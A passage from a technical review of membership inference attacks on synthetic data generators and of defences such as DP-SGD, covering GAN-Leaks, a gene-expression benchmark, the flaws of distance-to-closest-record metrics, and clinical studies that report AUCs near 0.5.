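They compare the GAN's guarantee with that of picking n of the m real records at random and publishing them unchanged. That procedure satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = n/m, although it completely exposes everyone whose record is picked. Since the GAN's guarantee shrinks at the same rate, they conclude that developers need a method such as noisy training to get meaningful differential privacy.

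### Clipped and noisy gradients

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). In a GAN, the developer can apply it to the discriminator alone, because the generator never handles the real records. Each discriminator update then works as follows:

1. The developer computes a separate gradient for every training record in the batch. This is the change in the weights that the record calls for.
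2. Any gradient longer than a fixed limit C gets scaled down to length C, so no record can have more than a fixed influence on the update.
3. The developer adds up the gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and updates the discriminator with the result.

The noise hides whether any one record was in the batch. The generator learns only from the noisy discriminator, and processing the output of a differentially private procedure can't weaken its guarantee. The developer can therefore publish the generator, or as many samples as they like, without increasing ε or δ.

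Every update uses up some of the privacy budget. By simple addition, 10,000 updates with an ε of 0.01 each have a total ε of 100. An earlier theorem that Kairouz and colleagues quote, and then improve on, lowers the total to about 5.8 if a δ of 0.00001 is allowed. Even that total permits an AUC as high as 0.997.

Releasing only synthetic data and withholding the generator may protect privacy further. *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data* (2025) proves for linear regression that releasing only a few synthetic points can give a stronger guarantee than releasing the differentially private model. *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* (2026) finds that an improvement can remain even with infinitely many synthetic records. Linear regression is much simpler than a GAN, so a hospital can't yet count on this extra protection.

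### GAN-Leaks with an epsilon above ten billion

Chen and colleagues tested DP-SGD as a defence on PGGAN trained on celebrity faces. They left out their other GANs and datasets because the noise ruined the output quality. They set the clipping limit at 1 and the noise scale at 0.0001, the largest that still gave good images. The table compares their calibrated attacks on 20,000 training images.

| Attacker's access | AUC, ordinary training | AUC, DP-SGD |
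|---|---|---|
| Samples only | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Control of the noise input | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Generator's weights | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Training took ten times as long, and the FID rose from 14.86 to 15.63, a small loss of quality. The fall from 0.68 to 0.59 is a substantial improvement, but the fall from 0.54 to 0.53 could be due to chance if each group had 1,000 candidates.

With so little noise, ε exceeded 10^10. The corresponding AUC ceiling is almost exactly 1, so the guarantee puts no useful limit on the attack. With 64 training faces, the attack on samples reached an AUC of 1.00 with or without DP-SGD. The defence made the most difference at 2,048 faces, where it lowered the uncalibrated AUC from 0.79 to 0.68 with samples and from 0.83 to 0.70 with the generator's weights.

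Clipping and noise are a more accurate explanation for the protection against their attack that Chen and colleagues attribute to differential privacy, since the formal guarantee contributed nothing at this ε. Clipping limits how much an unusual record can influence the discriminator, and noise makes fine details of individual records harder to fit. Both can reduce overfitting, which these attacks depend on, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

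Another explanation is that real attackers are much weaker than the one in the definition of differential privacy. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?*, replaced the attacker who knows every other record with one who knows only a pool of records, half of which the developer drew at random for training. For certain pools, a procedure with an ε of 7.5 protects against this attacker as well as an ε of 0.1 would, which limits the attacker's accuracy to 52.5%. However, the procedure picks one option from a list at random, favouring those that fit the data, which is very different from a GAN. Dividing an ε of 10^10 by the same factor of 75 would also leave it above 100 million.

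A large ε doesn't always stop practical attacks either, as LOGAN's attack on the discriminator showed at an ε of 28.3.

### Why a low AUC can't certify a small epsilon

Turning the AUC ceiling around gives a lower limit on ε. With δ = 0,

$$\varepsilon \geq \ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1 - \text{AUC}}$$

Ignoring sampling error, an AUC of 0.53 shows only that ε is at least 0.12. It is equally compatible with an ε of 10^10, the value Chen and colleagues calculated. To prove that ε is small, a developer has to analyse the training procedure, because an experiment can try only some of the possible attacks.

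*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) gives an extreme example called "name and shame". The procedure publishes whether one chosen person is in the training set and ignores all other data. With 20,000 members and as many non-members, the best attack has an AUC of about 0.50003. But the procedure doesn't satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε with δ = 0, because it never outputs "yes" without that person's record. Adding more people to the test brings the AUC closer to 0.5, but the procedure still reveals whether that person is a member.

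Attacking one vulnerable record over many training runs gives a much more informative lower limit on ε. Stadler and colleagues' attacker had an advantage above 0.995 for one Texas patient. Taken at face value, that rules out any ε below about 6 for CTGAN. An average over thousands of typical patients would probably have missed this. Aerni and colleagues recommend a similar approach for testing defences, in which the tester plants artificial records that imitate the most vulnerable ones, adapts a strong attack to the defence, and measures the TPR at a low FPR on the planted records only.

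They applied this method to five defences for image classifiers without formal guarantees, and found that earlier tests had underestimated the leakage about tenfold. DP-SGD with too little noise to give a meaningful ε protected the vulnerable records better than any of the five, at similar accuracy. This supports using DP-SGD with little noise as a practical defence, if the developer tests it like any other defence and doesn't present its ε as a guarantee.

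### MEGAN: a defence without differential privacy

Shateri, Messina and colleagues (2023), in *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack*, proposed a defence that changes only the generator's objective. An ordinary generator tries to make the discriminator return values near 1 for its samples. Their maximum entropy GAN, or MEGAN, tries to make the discriminator as uncertain as possible, by maximising

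$$H(D) = -D\log D - (1 - D)\log(1 - D)$$

where D is the discriminator's output for a generated sample. H is highest at D = 0.5, so the new objective works against an overfitted discriminator's separation of members from other records. In theory, MEGAN has the same end point as an ordinary GAN, and like an ordinary GAN it doesn't penalise copying training records.

Shateri and colleagues trained GANs on 10% of MNIST (digits) and 10% of Fashion-MNIST (clothing), then ran LOGAN's attack using the target GAN's discriminator. They compared their defence, MEGAN, with three others. MIMGAN, which they also developed, uses an extra network to limit how much a generated image reveals about the training images. PrivGAN splits the data, trains a GAN on each part, and trains the generators so that a classifier can't tell which generator made a sample. DP-GAN uses differential privacy. The table gives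 the share of images the attack named as members that really were members, which would be 10% with random guessing. It also gives a classifier's accuracy, which measures how useful the generated data is.

| Model | Attack, digits | Usefulness, digits | Attack, clothing | Usefulness, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 59.2% | 96.9% | 44.5% | 81.0% |
| MEGAN | 12.1% | 94.2% | 12.2% | 77.2% |
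| MIMGAN | 13.0% | 93.0% | 11.4% | 77.7% |
| PrivGAN | 12.2% | 77.5% | 13.0% | 67.1% |
| DP-GAN | 10.1% | 59.7% | 10.4% | 56.2% |

(The paper describes the usefulness measure in two ways, once as a classifier trained on real images and tested on generated ones, and once the other way round.)

MEGAN removed most of the signal while making the data only slightly less useful. With 7,000 members among 70,000 images, random guessing would score 10% with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so 12.1% is still better than chance. The comparison with DP-GAN is less informative because DP-GAN's data were so much worse. A fairer test would reduce DP-GAN's noise until its data were about as useful as MEGAN's, as Aerni and colleagues did in their comparison.

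In another test on the digits, Shateri and colleagues estimated that the total variation distance between the discriminator's outputs for members and non-members was 0.35 for an ordinary GAN and 0.06 for MEGAN. The formula that relates r to the AUC also applies here. It limits any attacker who sees only those outputs to an AUC of 0.79 against the ordinary GAN and 0.56 against MEGAN.

Both tests rely on the discriminator's output, which MEGAN's objective pushes towards 0.5, but a data release doesn't include the discriminator. The evidence about the samples is indirect. Shateri and colleagues divided the average distance from held-out images to their nearest training image by the same average for generated images, so a ratio above 1 would suggest copying. The ratio was 0.96 for the ordinary GAN and 0.93 for MEGAN. A hospital that wanted to publish MEGAN's output would still need to attack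 the samples directly and include its most unusual patients among the candidates.

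## Synthetic gene expression: eleven generators under the same attacks

In *Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation*, Öztürk, Afonja and colleagues (2026) attacked released samples directly. They trained eleven generators on data from the same cancer patients, ran the same attacks on each, and measured how useful the synthetic data was. Their benchmark grew out of the CAMDA 2025 Health Privacy Challenge, in which "blue" teams built generators and "red" teams were meant to attack them. No red team submitted a valid entry, so the organisers supplied all the attacks.

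The records are gene expression profiles, which measure how active each gene is in a tissue sample. Such a profile can help identify a person because gene activity partly depends on DNA. The profiles came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection used here in place of hospital data that can't be shared. One cohort has 1,094 breast cancer patients, divided into five subtypes. The mixed cohort has 5,222 patients with 12 types of cancer, including 824 whose profiles were used only as reference data. Each profile covers 978 genes chosen to capture most of the variation in the rest.

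In each of five rounds, Öztürk and colleagues trained every generator on four fifths of the patients and held out the remaining fifth as non-members. Each round therefore had about 875 members and 219 non-members in the breast cohort, and about 3,518 members and 880 non-members in the mixed cohort. For an attack that performs at chance, the standard error of the AUC in a single round is 0.022 in the breast cohort and 0.011 in the mixed cohort.

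### The generators and their privacy budgets

Three of the generators are GANs: WGAN-GP, CTGAN, and DP-CTGAN, a version of CTGAN trained with clipped and noisy gradients. The other eight work as follows:

- MVN fits a multivariate normal distribution to the patients of each cancer type and draws new profiles from it.
- NMF compresses the profiles into 50 components, groups similar patients, and draws each gene's value from its average and spread within a group. P-NMF adds noise to the group averages.
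- CVAE is a conditional variational autoencoder, which generates profiles for a chosen cancer type. DP-CVAE is its differentially private version, and CVAE-GMM draws its latent codes from a distribution fitted to the real patients' codes.
- Embedded Diffusion is a diffusion model.
- DP-PGM divides each gene's values into four ranges, counts the patients in each range for each cancer type, adds noise to the counts, and generates profiles that match them.

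In the main comparison, DP-CVAE and DP-PGM have an epsilon of 4, which still permits an attack AUC of up to 0.98. DP-CTGAN needed an epsilon of 50, which puts no useful limit on an attack, because estimating the ranges of 978 genes used much of the privacy budget and training was unstable or failed at epsilons below 45. Embedded Diffusion also adds noise to its gradients, but so little that Öztürk and colleagues don't count it as differentially private. P-NMF has no formal privacy guarantee either.

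Even DP-PGM's guarantee has a gap, because the method sets the boundaries between its four ranges from the real data without adding noise, and the privacy accounting leaves this step out. The design follows *Towards Biologically Plausible and Private Gene Expression Data Generation* (2024), which compared five differentially private methods. In *Federated Generation of Synthetic RNA-seq Data*, Filienko, De Cock and Pentyala (2026) adapted the method so that several hospitals could train it together without sharing their records. They point out that the original method also reveals each range's average value without formal protection.

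### The attacks

The attackers saw only the synthetic profiles and the candidates' real profiles. On both cohorts, Öztürk and colleagues ran the Monte Carlo attack, the GAN-Leaks nearest-sample attack and two confidence attacks. A confidence attack trains a classifier on the synthetic data to predict cancer type, applies it to each candidate, and treats a confident prediction as a sign of membership.

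On the mixed cohort, they added three attacks that use the 824 reference patients: calibrated GAN-Leaks, DOMIAS, and a version of LOGAN that separates synthetic from reference profiles. DOMIAS can't estimate densities across 978 genes, so they also ran these attacks on 100 selected genes or principal components, chosen in four ways. The breast cohort was too small to set aside any reference patients.

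The result reported for each generator is that of the most successful attack. If fifteen unrelated attacks all performed at chance level, the highest AUC among them in one round on the mixed cohort would average about 0.52. Comparisons between generators exclude the Monte Carlo attack because its radius depends on the generator, which makes its scores incomparable.

The set-up also helps the attacker because each candidate's profile is the exact measurement the generator trained on, processed in the same way. A real attacker would more likely have a profile from another sample or laboratory, which would differ somewhat even for the same patient.

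### Results by group

The table lists each generator's vulnerability and usefulness. To measure usefulness, Öztürk and colleagues trained a classifier on the synthetic data to predict cancer type (or breast cancer subtype). They tested it on held-out real patients and divided its F1 score by that of a classifier trained on real data. A value of 1 means the synthetic data was as useful as the real data for this task.

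| Generator | Highest AUC in its group | Usefulness, breast | Usefulness, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVAE | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| CVAE-GMM | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| MVN | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Embedded Diffusion | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| WGAN-GP | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| DP-PGM | near 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| NMF | near 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| DP-CVAE | near 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| CTGAN | near 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
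| DP-CTGAN | near 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| P-NMF | near 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The 0.91 came from CVAE, which was the most vulnerable generator on most measures. CVAE is trained to reconstruct each patient's profile, and the term that discourages memorising details has a weight of only 0.001. CVAE-GMM was not consistently more vulnerable than CVAE, even though it uses the real patients' codes again after training, which might be expected to increase leakage.

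WGAN-GP leaked far less here than in GAN-Leaks, where the nearest-sample attack had an AUC of 0.81 on a model trained on 1,024 hospital patients' records with 1,071 columns each. In the breast cohort, with slightly fewer patients and columns, no attack on WGAN-GP exceeded 0.57. In GAN-Leaks, the attacker had 20,000 synthetic records instead of about 875, the data were yes/no entries instead of continuous measurements, and the networks were different. A hospital therefore can't infer its own risk from an AUC published for the same kind of GAN, even if the training sets are similar in size.

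More useful generators tended to leak more. On the mixed cohort, the correlation between usefulness and the best attack's AUC was statistically significant, although it is based on only eleven generators. MVN is the main exception. It had the best usefulness scores in both cohorts but an AUC no higher than 0.57.

MVN may leak more than its AUC suggests, at least on the breast cohort, where each subtype has far fewer patients than there are genes. A normal distribution fitted to so few patients can produce only weighted combinations of their profiles. With two patients and three genes, for example, every synthetic profile would lie on the line through the two members' profiles, but a new patient's profile almost never would. Öztürk and colleagues add a little noise in every direction for numerical stability, which moves the synthetic profiles slightly off the line. An attacker with enough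 synthetic profiles of one subtype could estimate the equivalent of this line in 978 dimensions and measure each candidate's distance from it. If the added noise is small, this could separate members from non-members almost perfectly. None of the attacks in the benchmark tests for it directly.

### Safe because it learned little

CTGAN's AUC was near 0.5, but Öztürk and colleagues conclude that its apparent resistance to attacks may mainly reflect how little it learned. On the mixed cohort, a classifier trained on CTGAN's output did hardly better than guessing at ranking real patients by cancer type. The output reproduced none of the differences in gene activity between cancer types that the team looked for, and it contained strong correlations between genes that are unrelated in real patients.

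They suspect CTGAN failed because of its design. It converts each column into a form suited to tables that mix categories and numbers, which may work badly for hundreds of continuous gene measurements. We can't infer from this failure how private CTGAN is on ordinary tables, where it produces better data.

DP-CTGAN has the same problem, so we can't attribute its low AUC to the noise it adds. Of the three GANs, only WGAN-GP produced data good enough for us to infer much about privacy from its AUC.

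DP-PGM's results are better evidence for differential privacy. Its synthetic data kept 91% of the real data's usefulness on the mixed cohort, and the attacks' AUC stayed near 0.5. But the data lost most of the relationships between genes, because DP-PGM counts each gene separately within a cancer type. Researchers could use the data to predict cancer types, but not to study how genes work together.

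Öztürk and colleagues also varied epsilon from 1 to 50. Usefulness generally rose with epsilon, while the attacks improved only slightly and stayed near chance. As with the face generators in GAN-Leaks, the attacks were much less successful than the privacy guarantee permits.

### An AUC of 0.57 beside a TPR of 0.72

Öztürk and colleagues report each generator's highest AUC and its highest TPR at an FPR of 10%. CVAE's two figures are compatible, because a TPR of 0.92 at that FPR requires an AUC of at least 0.83 (0.9 × 0.92), and its highest AUC was 0.91.

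For the middle group, the reported TPRs and AUCs are inconsistent. Calibrated GAN-Leaks had a TPR of up to 0.72 against WGAN-GP and Embedded Diffusion. On a single ROC curve, this requires an AUC of at least 0.648, but the highest AUC in the group is 0.57.

The two figures conflict even if they come from different variants of the attack. They may, since calibrated GAN-Leaks had its highest TPRs with all 978 genes and its highest AUCs with 100 selected genes. But the variant with a TPR of 0.72 must have an AUC of at least 0.648, and the reported AUC is supposed to be the highest of any variant, so it should be at least that high too.

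Small numbers don't explain the gap either, because an FPR of 10% on the mixed cohort allows 88 false alarms. If the 0.72 came from one unusual round and the 0.57 from an average, that round's AUC would have to be at least seven standard errors above the average. Linear interpolation between ROC points to find the TPR at exactly 10% FPR can't explain the gap, since the AUC is the area under the same interpolated lines.

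Tied scores could explain it. Suppose rounding gives the same top score to 72% of members and 65% of non-members, and the other scores carry no information. No threshold gives an FPR of 10%, because the attack must flag either nobody or at least 65% of the non-members. A program that takes the first threshold with an FPR of at least 10% would report a TPR of 0.72, although the FPR at that threshold is 0.65. The AUC, which counts ties as half, would be about 0.54.

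The DOMIAS results conflict even more. Using principal components, DOMIAS had a TPR of about 1.0 at an FPR of 10% against CTGAN, DP-CTGAN and P-NMF. This requires an AUC of at least 0.9, but the best AUCs for these generators were near 0.5. Öztürk and colleagues interpret the high TPR as a sign that the generators collapsed rather than as a privacy leak. They argue that DOMIAS easily separates members when the synthetic distribution is badly wrong.

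They are probably right that it isn't a leak, but their explanation is incomplete. Collapsed output is easy to tell from real profiles, but the members and non-members are all real patients from the same cohort, so the generator's flaws alone don't distinguish members from non-members. Tied scores would explain both figures. If the synthetic profiles are so far from every real patient that the computer rounds each estimated density to zero, all candidates get the same score. A program that flags every candidate at the threshold would then report a TPR of 1.0, but the actual FPR would also be 1.0 and the AUC would be exactly 0.5.

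The article gives no formula for the TPR at a fixed FPR, so ties are only a possible explanation. Öztürk and colleagues have published their code and data, so anyone could check by rerunning the attacks and printing the actual FPR next to each TPR. Until then, WGAN-GP's place in the middle group is provisional, because its AUC suggests a slight leak but its TPR, if correct, would mean an attacker could find most of the training patients with few false alarms.

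### Reporting the strongest attack

No attack was best in every case. On the breast cohort, GAN-Leaks was strongest against the most vulnerable generators, but for the others the best attack was sometimes a distance attack and sometimes a confidence attack. On the mixed cohort, attacks that used reference data were usually the strongest. Gene selection also mattered, although it did not change how the generators ranked by AUC.

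Öztürk and colleagues therefore advise data holders to run several attacks on each generator and report the strongest. They found no measure of data quality that predicts leakage reliably enough to replace the attacks.

Tucker, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Privacy of Synthetic Gene Expression Data*, show how much the choice of attack can matter. They attacked a CVAE from the challenge's 2026 round, which used the same two cohorts with slightly different patient numbers. On the mixed cohort, a simple distance attack with reference data reached an AUC of 0.83, but DOMIAS reached 0.48, so a tester who ran only DOMIAS would have approved a release that exposes many patients.

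Tucker and colleagues then improved the distance attack by removing the 100 largest patterns (principal components) in the gene expression data, which account for 91% of the variation, and measuring distances using what remained. The largest patterns reflect the type of cancer, and a good generator reproduces them for members and non-members alike. The AUC rose to 0.90, and the TPR at an FPR of 1% rose from 38% to 60%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the higher figures come from a single random split of the patients, while the lower ones come from a different test averaged over three generators.

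On the breast cohort, where the researchers had no separate reference patients, the same step left the AUC at 0.72. They conclude that the risk of a release depends partly on what other data an attacker can get. As public collections of gene expression data grow, a release that passes a test today may become easier to attack.

Another of their experiments shows a weakness in reporting the strongest attack. They searched 86,098 combinations of biological pathways for the set of genes that best revealed members of one generator's training set. On other generators, the 63 genes they selected did worse than all 978, with an AUC of 0.68 against 0.72 on the breast cohort and 0.70 against 0.83 on the mixed one. When a tester uses the true membership labels to pick the best of many attacks, some of that attack's success may be luck. In a five-round design like the benchmark's, the tester could choose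 the attack using four rounds and report its result on the fifth.

Tucker and colleagues also found a case in which the AUC and the TPR disagree without contradicting each other. On the breast cohort, they compared each candidate only with synthetic patients of the same subtype. The TPR at an FPR of 1% rose from 20% to 33%, while the AUC slipped from 0.72 to 0.70. An attack can get better at picking out a few members while ranking everyone else slightly worse. (The 33% rests on about three false alarms, and here too the two figures come from different tests.)

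### Distance to closest record

Many developers skip the attacks and report the distance to closest record (DCR). It resembles the nearest-sample attack but measures in the opposite direction:

$$\text{DCR}(g) = \min_{x \in \text{training set}} d(g, x) \qquad \text{attack distance}(x) = \min_{g \in \text{synthetic data}} d(x, g)$$

DCR measures the distance from each synthetic record g to the nearest training record. The developer averages these distances, or takes a low percentile, to get one number for the whole release. The attack instead starts from a real person x and gives each person a separate score.

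Average DCR and the attack's AUC can suggest opposite conclusions about privacy. Suppose four members have values 0, 10, 20 and 30, and four non-members have values 5, 12, 18 and 28. A collapsed generator produces 9.8, 9.9, 10.1 and 10.2. The average DCR is only 0.15, which suggests a serious leak, and the member at 10 is exposed. But the other members are at least 9.8 from any synthetic record, and the attack's AUC is 0.375.

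The average distance to closest record (DCR) can also fail to reveal a copied record. If one synthetic record in 1,000 duplicates a patient's training record and every other one is 10 away from its nearest training record, the average DCR is 9.99. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) uses a version of DCR that counts the unusually close synthetic records and compares that count with the number expected from distances between real records.

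Papers also use the name "DCR" for different measures. *Categorical Prior Lock-in* (2026) reports both a "DCR ratio", based on distances from synthetic to real records, and a "DCR-MIA", which is the nearest-sample attack. *A Systematic Evaluation of Generative Models on Tabular Transportation Data* (2025) defines its DCR ratio using distances from real to synthetic records, as the attack does. It divides the distance from training records to their nearest synthetic record by the same distance for held-out records. A ratio below 1 suggests that the generator's output is biased towards its training records, which makes this measure much closer to a membership test than ordinary DCR is.

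A raw DCR also means little without a comparison. Filienko and colleagues used it to measure output privacy, and it rose from 12.3 with 200 genes to 34.6 with 979 at the same epsilon. Much of that rise is probably due to summing differences over more genes.

Öztürk and colleagues divided the DCR by the corresponding distance between held-out and training patients. Across their eleven generators, a larger ratio generally went with a lower attack AUC, as it should if DCR measures privacy. The strength of this relationship varied between attacks, and when they measured attack success by TPR at 10% FPR instead of AUC, its direction varied too. They conclude that DCR is not a reliable measure of privacy on its own.

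On the mixed cohort, MVN and NMF had almost the same ratio (1.24), but MVN was in the middle group for vulnerability, while attacks on NMF performed near chance. DP-CTGAN had the largest ratio, 4.47, and its data were nearly useless. According to *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025), synthetic data has lost accuracy if it is much farther from the training records than held-out data is. Some of the correlation Öztürk and colleagues found may therefore only reflect that bad generators produce records far from all real ones and are also hard to attack.

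*The DCR Delusion* compared releases from the same generator, which largely avoids this problem, and found no relationship between average DCR and attack success. It also examined a test used in industry, which a release passes if the 5th percentile of its DCRs is at least as large as the same percentile for held-out real records. Every release that BayNet made from Adult census data passed, yet an attack had an AUC of at least 0.8 for 54 of the 1,000 training records.

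The most exposed record in those experiments belonged to the only person in the Adult data whose native country was the Netherlands. That country appeared in 92% of CTGAN's releases when this person was in the training set, and in none otherwise. The shadow-model attack reached an AUC of 0.94, and an attacker who only searched for the country would have reached 0.96. All of these releases passed the DCR test.

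Some papers still draw strong conclusions from DCR. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) trained a table generator on as few as 30 rows, found no DCRs near zero, and reported "no evidence of memorization". Exact copies are unlikely if no distances are near zero, but an attacker might still be able to tell the training rows from others.

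## Clinical studies that measure an AUC near 0.5

Three clinical studies from 2026 ran membership inference attacks on synthetic patient data and measured AUCs close to 0.5. Such a result may mean that the data reveals little about who was in the training set, or only that the attack was weak or the test was small.

### Disease records from rural Korea

In *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained CTGAN and a VAE on the health records of 5,831 people. Each record holds 13 laboratory results, five diagnoses, age and sex. The diagnoses they studied are uncommon. Of the 5,831 people, 7.5% have hyperlipidaemia and 48 (0.8%) have had a stroke. In each of 50 runs, they trained on nine tenths of the people (about 5,250 members) and held out the rest (about 580 non-members). They then averaged the results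 across runs.

In this indirect attack, the attacker queried a classifier trained on the synthetic data to predict whether a person has a certain disease, and used its output for each candidate as the membership score. The attacker also knew each variable's distribution in the population.

The AUC was between 0.496 and 0.502 across four diseases and both generators. At an FPR of 5%, the attack found 4.6% to 5.2% of the members. The largest gap between TPR and FPR at any threshold was 0.024 to 0.030. Random scores would produce a largest gap of 0.027 on average with groups of this size, so these gaps don't indicate a leak. Kim and colleagues state that all their confidence intervals include 0.5, but the interval for CTGAN and hypertension is 0.495 to 0.498. It is unsurprising for one of eight 95% intervals to exclude 0.5 by chance.

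The narrow intervals show that this attack does no better than guessing, but a better attack might succeed. The classifiers had learned little about the diseases, let alone about individual patients. Their AUC for distinguishing sick from healthy held-out patients was only 0.51 to 0.65.

The membership score was probably also a poor choice. The attack seems to have used the classifier's predicted risk, not its confidence in the right answer. The evidence is the study's "calibration gap", the difference between the scores and the actual share of members, which was 0.889 for stroke and the VAE. Members made up 90% of the candidates, so the average score must have been about 0.01, close to the share of people who have had a stroke. A classifier that had memorised its training records would predict a higher risk for sick members and a lower one for healthy members. Because the great majority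 of members were healthy, ranking people by risk would place most memorised members below comparable non-members.

Kim and colleagues argue that their attack could detect meaningful leakage if there were any. They could test this by running the attack on a classifier trained on the real records. If it failed there too, its failure on synthetic data would not be evidence that the synthetic data protects privacy. They acknowledge that such tests can't guarantee privacy against future attacks.

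The study's distance measurements are better evidence. They measure how far each real person's record is from the nearest synthetic record. With CTGAN, the median distance was 0.130 for both members and non-members, so there is no sign of a broad leak that the nearest-sample attack could use. The study also reports the 95th percentile, the 99th percentile and the average of the ten largest distances. It describes the 99th percentile as covering the 1% of people most vulnerable to replication, but those people are the farthest from any synthetic record. A copied record would appear among the smallest distances, which the study does not report.

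### 500 synthetic records and a concentration of 100%

Synthetic patients can have impossible combinations of values, such as a diastolic blood pressure above the systolic one. To reduce these errors, Masud and Hasan (2026), in *Improving Clinical Validity in Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Using Best-of-N Sampling*, had the generator produce N candidates for each record and kept the one that broke the fewest rules. They tested this with WGAN-GP and CTGAN on three public datasets, training on 70% of each. The table gives the AUC of their membership inference attack.

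| Data | Training records | WGAN-GP | CTGAN | CTGAN, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 3,577 | 0.4997 | 0.4555 | 0.4978 |
| Diabetes | 70,000 | 0.4902 | 0.4581 | 0.4657 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 48,019 | 0.5006 | 0.4980 | 0.5052 |

The article doesn't describe the attack, what the attacker knows or how many records the test used. The reported standard deviations of about 0.018 would fit a test with 500 members and 500 non-members.

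WGAN-GP's results are weak evidence about privacy because its output was so poor. Every stroke record it produced broke at least one rule, and its values were distributed very differently from the real ones in all three datasets. CTGAN's data were much more realistic, but the study evaluated only 500 synthetic records per method. If all 500 synthetic diabetes records were exact copies of different members' records, they would expose only 0.7% of the 70,000 members. An attack that identified those members and guessed about everyone else would have an AUC of about 0.504, or 0.505 on the cardiovascular data. A test of this size couldn't distinguish either value from chance.

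Masud and Hasan also measured concentration, the share of synthetic records that lie unusually close to a real record, meaning closer than the 1st percentile of the distances (DCRs) in a baseline made by random sampling. With best-of-16 selection, CTGAN's concentration was 22.6% on the stroke data and 100% on the cardiovascular data.

The distances indicate that the 100% means only that CTGAN's records were closer to real patients than WGAN-GP's unrealistic ones were, not that CTGAN copied patients wholesale. The selected CTGAN records had a mean DCR of 3.18 and a standard deviation of 2.21, so the largest must have been at least 4.7. If all of them were below the baseline's 1st percentile, then about 99% of the baseline's distances exceeded 4.7. CTGAN's own random samples can't have been that baseline, because their mean DCR was only 3.58. WGAN-GP's mean was 25.93, which is consistent with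 a baseline that high.

They conclude that an AUC near 0.5 may greatly understate the risk and give users a false sense of safety. That warning is justified, but the small number of synthetic records supports it better than the concentration figure does.

### When the AUC is below 0.5

On the stroke data, the attack on CTGAN had an AUC of 0.4555, so it ranked the non-member above the member in about 54% of pairs. An attacker who knew that members tend to score lower could reverse the ranking and reach an AUC of 0.5445, which would be a real but weak leak.

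The result may also be noise. Its standard deviation is 0.0174, so it is 2.6 standard deviations below 0.5. Random guessing would give an AUC at least that far from 0.5, in either direction, about 1% of the time. But the study reports 17 AUCs, and if they were independent and all came from random guessing, at least one would be this extreme about 16% of the time. The AUC of 0.4581 on the diabetes data is also low, at 2.3 standard deviations below 0.5, which makes chance alone a somewhat less likely explanation.

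Masud and Hasan calculated the standard deviation by resampling the test records for one trained model, so it doesn't measure how much the AUC would vary if they trained CTGAN again. It therefore can't settle whether an AUC below 0.5 is due to chance. If ten new runs, each with a fresh random split of the patients, all gave an AUC below 0.5, chance would be a poor explanation, since ten independent runs at chance would do this about once in 1,024 attempts. An attacker could then use shadow models to learn whether members score higher or lower than non-members.

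Fresh splits matter because the original members might happen to include more patients with unusual records. The members would then score low with almost any generator, and retraining on the same split would give the same low AUC each time. One way to check is to swap two groups of equal size and train on the former non-members. The AUC should rise from 0.4555 to about 0.5445 if the difference lies in the patients, but stay below 0.5 if training itself lowers members' scores.

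Testers shouldn't reverse an attack's scores after seeing the true labels and report the higher AUC. With this standard deviation, a tester who always reported the larger of the AUC and 1 − AUC would report an average of 0.514 for an attack that only guesses.

### Intensive-care time series

Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues ran the most thorough of the three tests, reported in *Generative clinical time series models...* (2026). Their records come from MIMIC-IV, a US hospital database. Each record covers the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay and has nine measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, at ten-minute intervals.

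The four generators tested were GHOSTS, a GAN for hospital time series; HALO, a language model; KoVAE, a variational autoencoder; and Diffusion-TS, a diffusion model. The training sets ranged from 25 to 21,057 stays, and each test had as many non-members as members. The attacker had 20,000 synthetic records and, in some attacks, reference records from MIMIC-IV or eICU, a database covering other US hospitals. The table gives the AUC of the Monte Carlo attack, which uses only the synthetic records.

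| Training stays | GHOSTS | HALO | KoVAE | Diffusion-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 250 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 21,057 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With 25 members and 25 non-members, the standard error of the AUC at chance is 0.08, so even the AUC of 0.64 for GHOSTS could be luck. With more than 500 stays in the training set, no attack did better than guessing against any generator. On small training sets, reference data from eICU helped the attacker about as much as data from MIMIC-IV, so an attacker doesn't need other records from the hospital that released the data.

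Zhumagambetov and colleagues also checked whether their attacks could find a leak that was certainly there. Instead of synthetic data, they gave each attack 80% of the real training records. An attack that recognised every copied record and guessed about the remaining members would have an AUC of 0.90. With 21,057 training stays, the results were:

| Attack | AUC with 80% of the real training data |
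|---|---|
| Nearest sample | 0.90 |
| Monte Carlo | 0.82 |
| DOMIAS, kernel density version | 0.59 |
| Nearest sample, calibrated with reference records | 0.53 |
| DOMIAS, flow version | 0.50 |
| LOGAN, with reference records | 0.50 |

The nearest-sample and Monte Carlo attacks passed this check. The other attacks detected little or no leakage even though most of the "synthetic" data was the training set, so their failure against the generators is not evidence of privacy.

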